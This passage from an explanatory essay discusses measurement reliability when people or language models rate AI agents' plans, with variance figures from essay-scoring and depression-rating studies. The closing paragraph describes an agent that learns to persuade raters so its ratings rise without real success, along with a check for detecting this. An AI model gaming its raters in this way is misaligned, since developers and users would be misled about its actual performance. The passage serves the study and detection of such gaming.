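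A "cannot tell" option lets raters say that a plan's success depends on something unknown, such as the baggage fee, but the developer may then drop those plans. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* tested a similar exclusion with automatic raters, setting aside patients on whom fewer than 80 per cent of the raters agreed. Accuracy on the remaining patients was higher, mostly because the difficult cases had been removed. The rule kept 82 of 104 people without a positive depression screen but only 24 of 45 people with one. When a rater marks a plan "cannot tell", someone should look up the missing fact. Raters may also underuse the option, just as students in Pochampally's study often failed to ask for facts that a scenario plainly left out.

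Critiques can point out what a rater missed, but they can also mislead. In Palta and colleagues' study, a model's arguments made it harder for people to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the model had to argue both sides regardless of the truth. A critic that is usually right should do better, as the AI in Wu and colleagues' fact-checking task did. If every rater sees the same critique, they can all repeat its mistakes, as with a shared draft. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) has a design worth copying, in which some annotators see a model's suggestions and others work without them.

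### Could language models do the rating?

Language models can rate thousands of plans cheaply and without tiring, but they disagree with each other as people do. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* compared two trained human raters with seven models on 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese. The residual variance, which combines chance with differences in how a rater scores a particular essay, was more than four times as large for the models. On email-writing tasks, adding a second model to a panel of one person and one model made the scores less reliable, because a simple average then gave the models two-thirds of the weight. Some of these models date from 2023, and two people are too few to represent human raters.

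The depression study combined 11 models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 automatic raters, which read 189 interviews. The choice of model accounted for 30.0 per cent of the variance in symptom scores, while stable differences between patients accounted for 10.5 per cent. A score from one model with one wording and format had a dependability of 0.11. Averaging over all the models, five wordings and three formats raised this only to 0.53. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of patients flagged as depressed by 21 percentage points. These were fairly small open models, and the best current ones may be more consistent.

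Larger commercial models have similar problems. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56, yet the harshest model's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's. Asking the same model several times made its scores steadier but did not make them accurate. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by 133 points, so a developer who updated the rater mid-project could easily conclude that the agent had got worse.

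Some of the error in model ratings can be corrected. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct the offset in one harsh model's scores, which cut the share of essays it put on the wrong side of a pass mark from 57 to 26 per cent. That is still far too high for decisions about individual plans. Using several models also helps. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* describes a safety test in which three judges with three prompt wordings had about half the standard error of one judge with one wording, at nine times the cost. A much larger design, at 120 times the cost, reduced the standard error by only another 5 per cent.

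Averaging over models doesn't remove the errors they share. When each automatic rater in the depression study had to select the same number of patients, two raters typically disagreed on 18 per cent of patients, but each disagreed with the patients' questionnaires on 24 per cent. The models therefore differed from the questionnaires partly in the same way.

Developers often test a model rater by how well it matches people, which rewards it for copying their mistakes. As *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* points out, replacing a person with a more accurate model would lower the agreement. Suppose a model looks up the baggage fees and gives the Lisbon plan a 2, while the three people who missed the fees all give it a 5. The model fails the test, but a model that also missed the fees would pass. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, a model was more accurate than the trainees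 and about as accurate as a senior researcher, so matching the trainees would have been the wrong goal. A fairer test for both models and people is to have them rate plans that someone has carried out.

### Ranking agents, approving a plan and building training data

Ranking agents requires many tasks, with the same raters and framings used for every agent. One or two ratings per plan may be enough, because errors on single plans average out over the tasks. The tasks must also be hard enough to separate the agents. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), raters disagreed little on one measure, but its generalizability coefficient was only 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum. Harder tasks would help much more in such a case than additional raters would.

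When one person approves one plan, there are no other ratings to average out that person's errors. A single rating in the invented example has a reliability of 0.30, and differences in harshness, which the example leaves out, would lower it further. But if that person is the user, their tastes are part of what makes the plan good, so the plan-by-rater variance counts as signal and the reliability rises to 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Money is probably better spent on checking what the fare includes than on getting a second opinion about how the plan reads. The form should have a separate question about permission, because only the user can give it.

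For training data, the developer must decide how to divide a limited number of ratings among plans. Suppose each task gets 20 ratings and training favours the highest-rated plan. The table applies the last section's formula for the gain in quality to the invented components. Each rating of a plan comes from a different rater and uses a different framing.

| Plans per task | Ratings per plan | Reliability | Gain in quality (standard deviations) |
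|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.46 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The most reliable ratings here give the smallest gain because they leave the developer with fewer plans to choose from. Collecting two ratings per plan gives about as large a gain as any other number, and it lets the developer measure disagreement, which is impossible with only one rating per plan.

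This calculation assumes that raters share no errors, so the developer needs to keep checking that assumption as the agent changes. After each round of training, the developer can carry out a new random sample of plans and hide the agent's explanations from half the raters. If ratings rise while success rates stay flat, or if ratings rise only among raters who see the explanations, the agent has probably learned to persuade raters.
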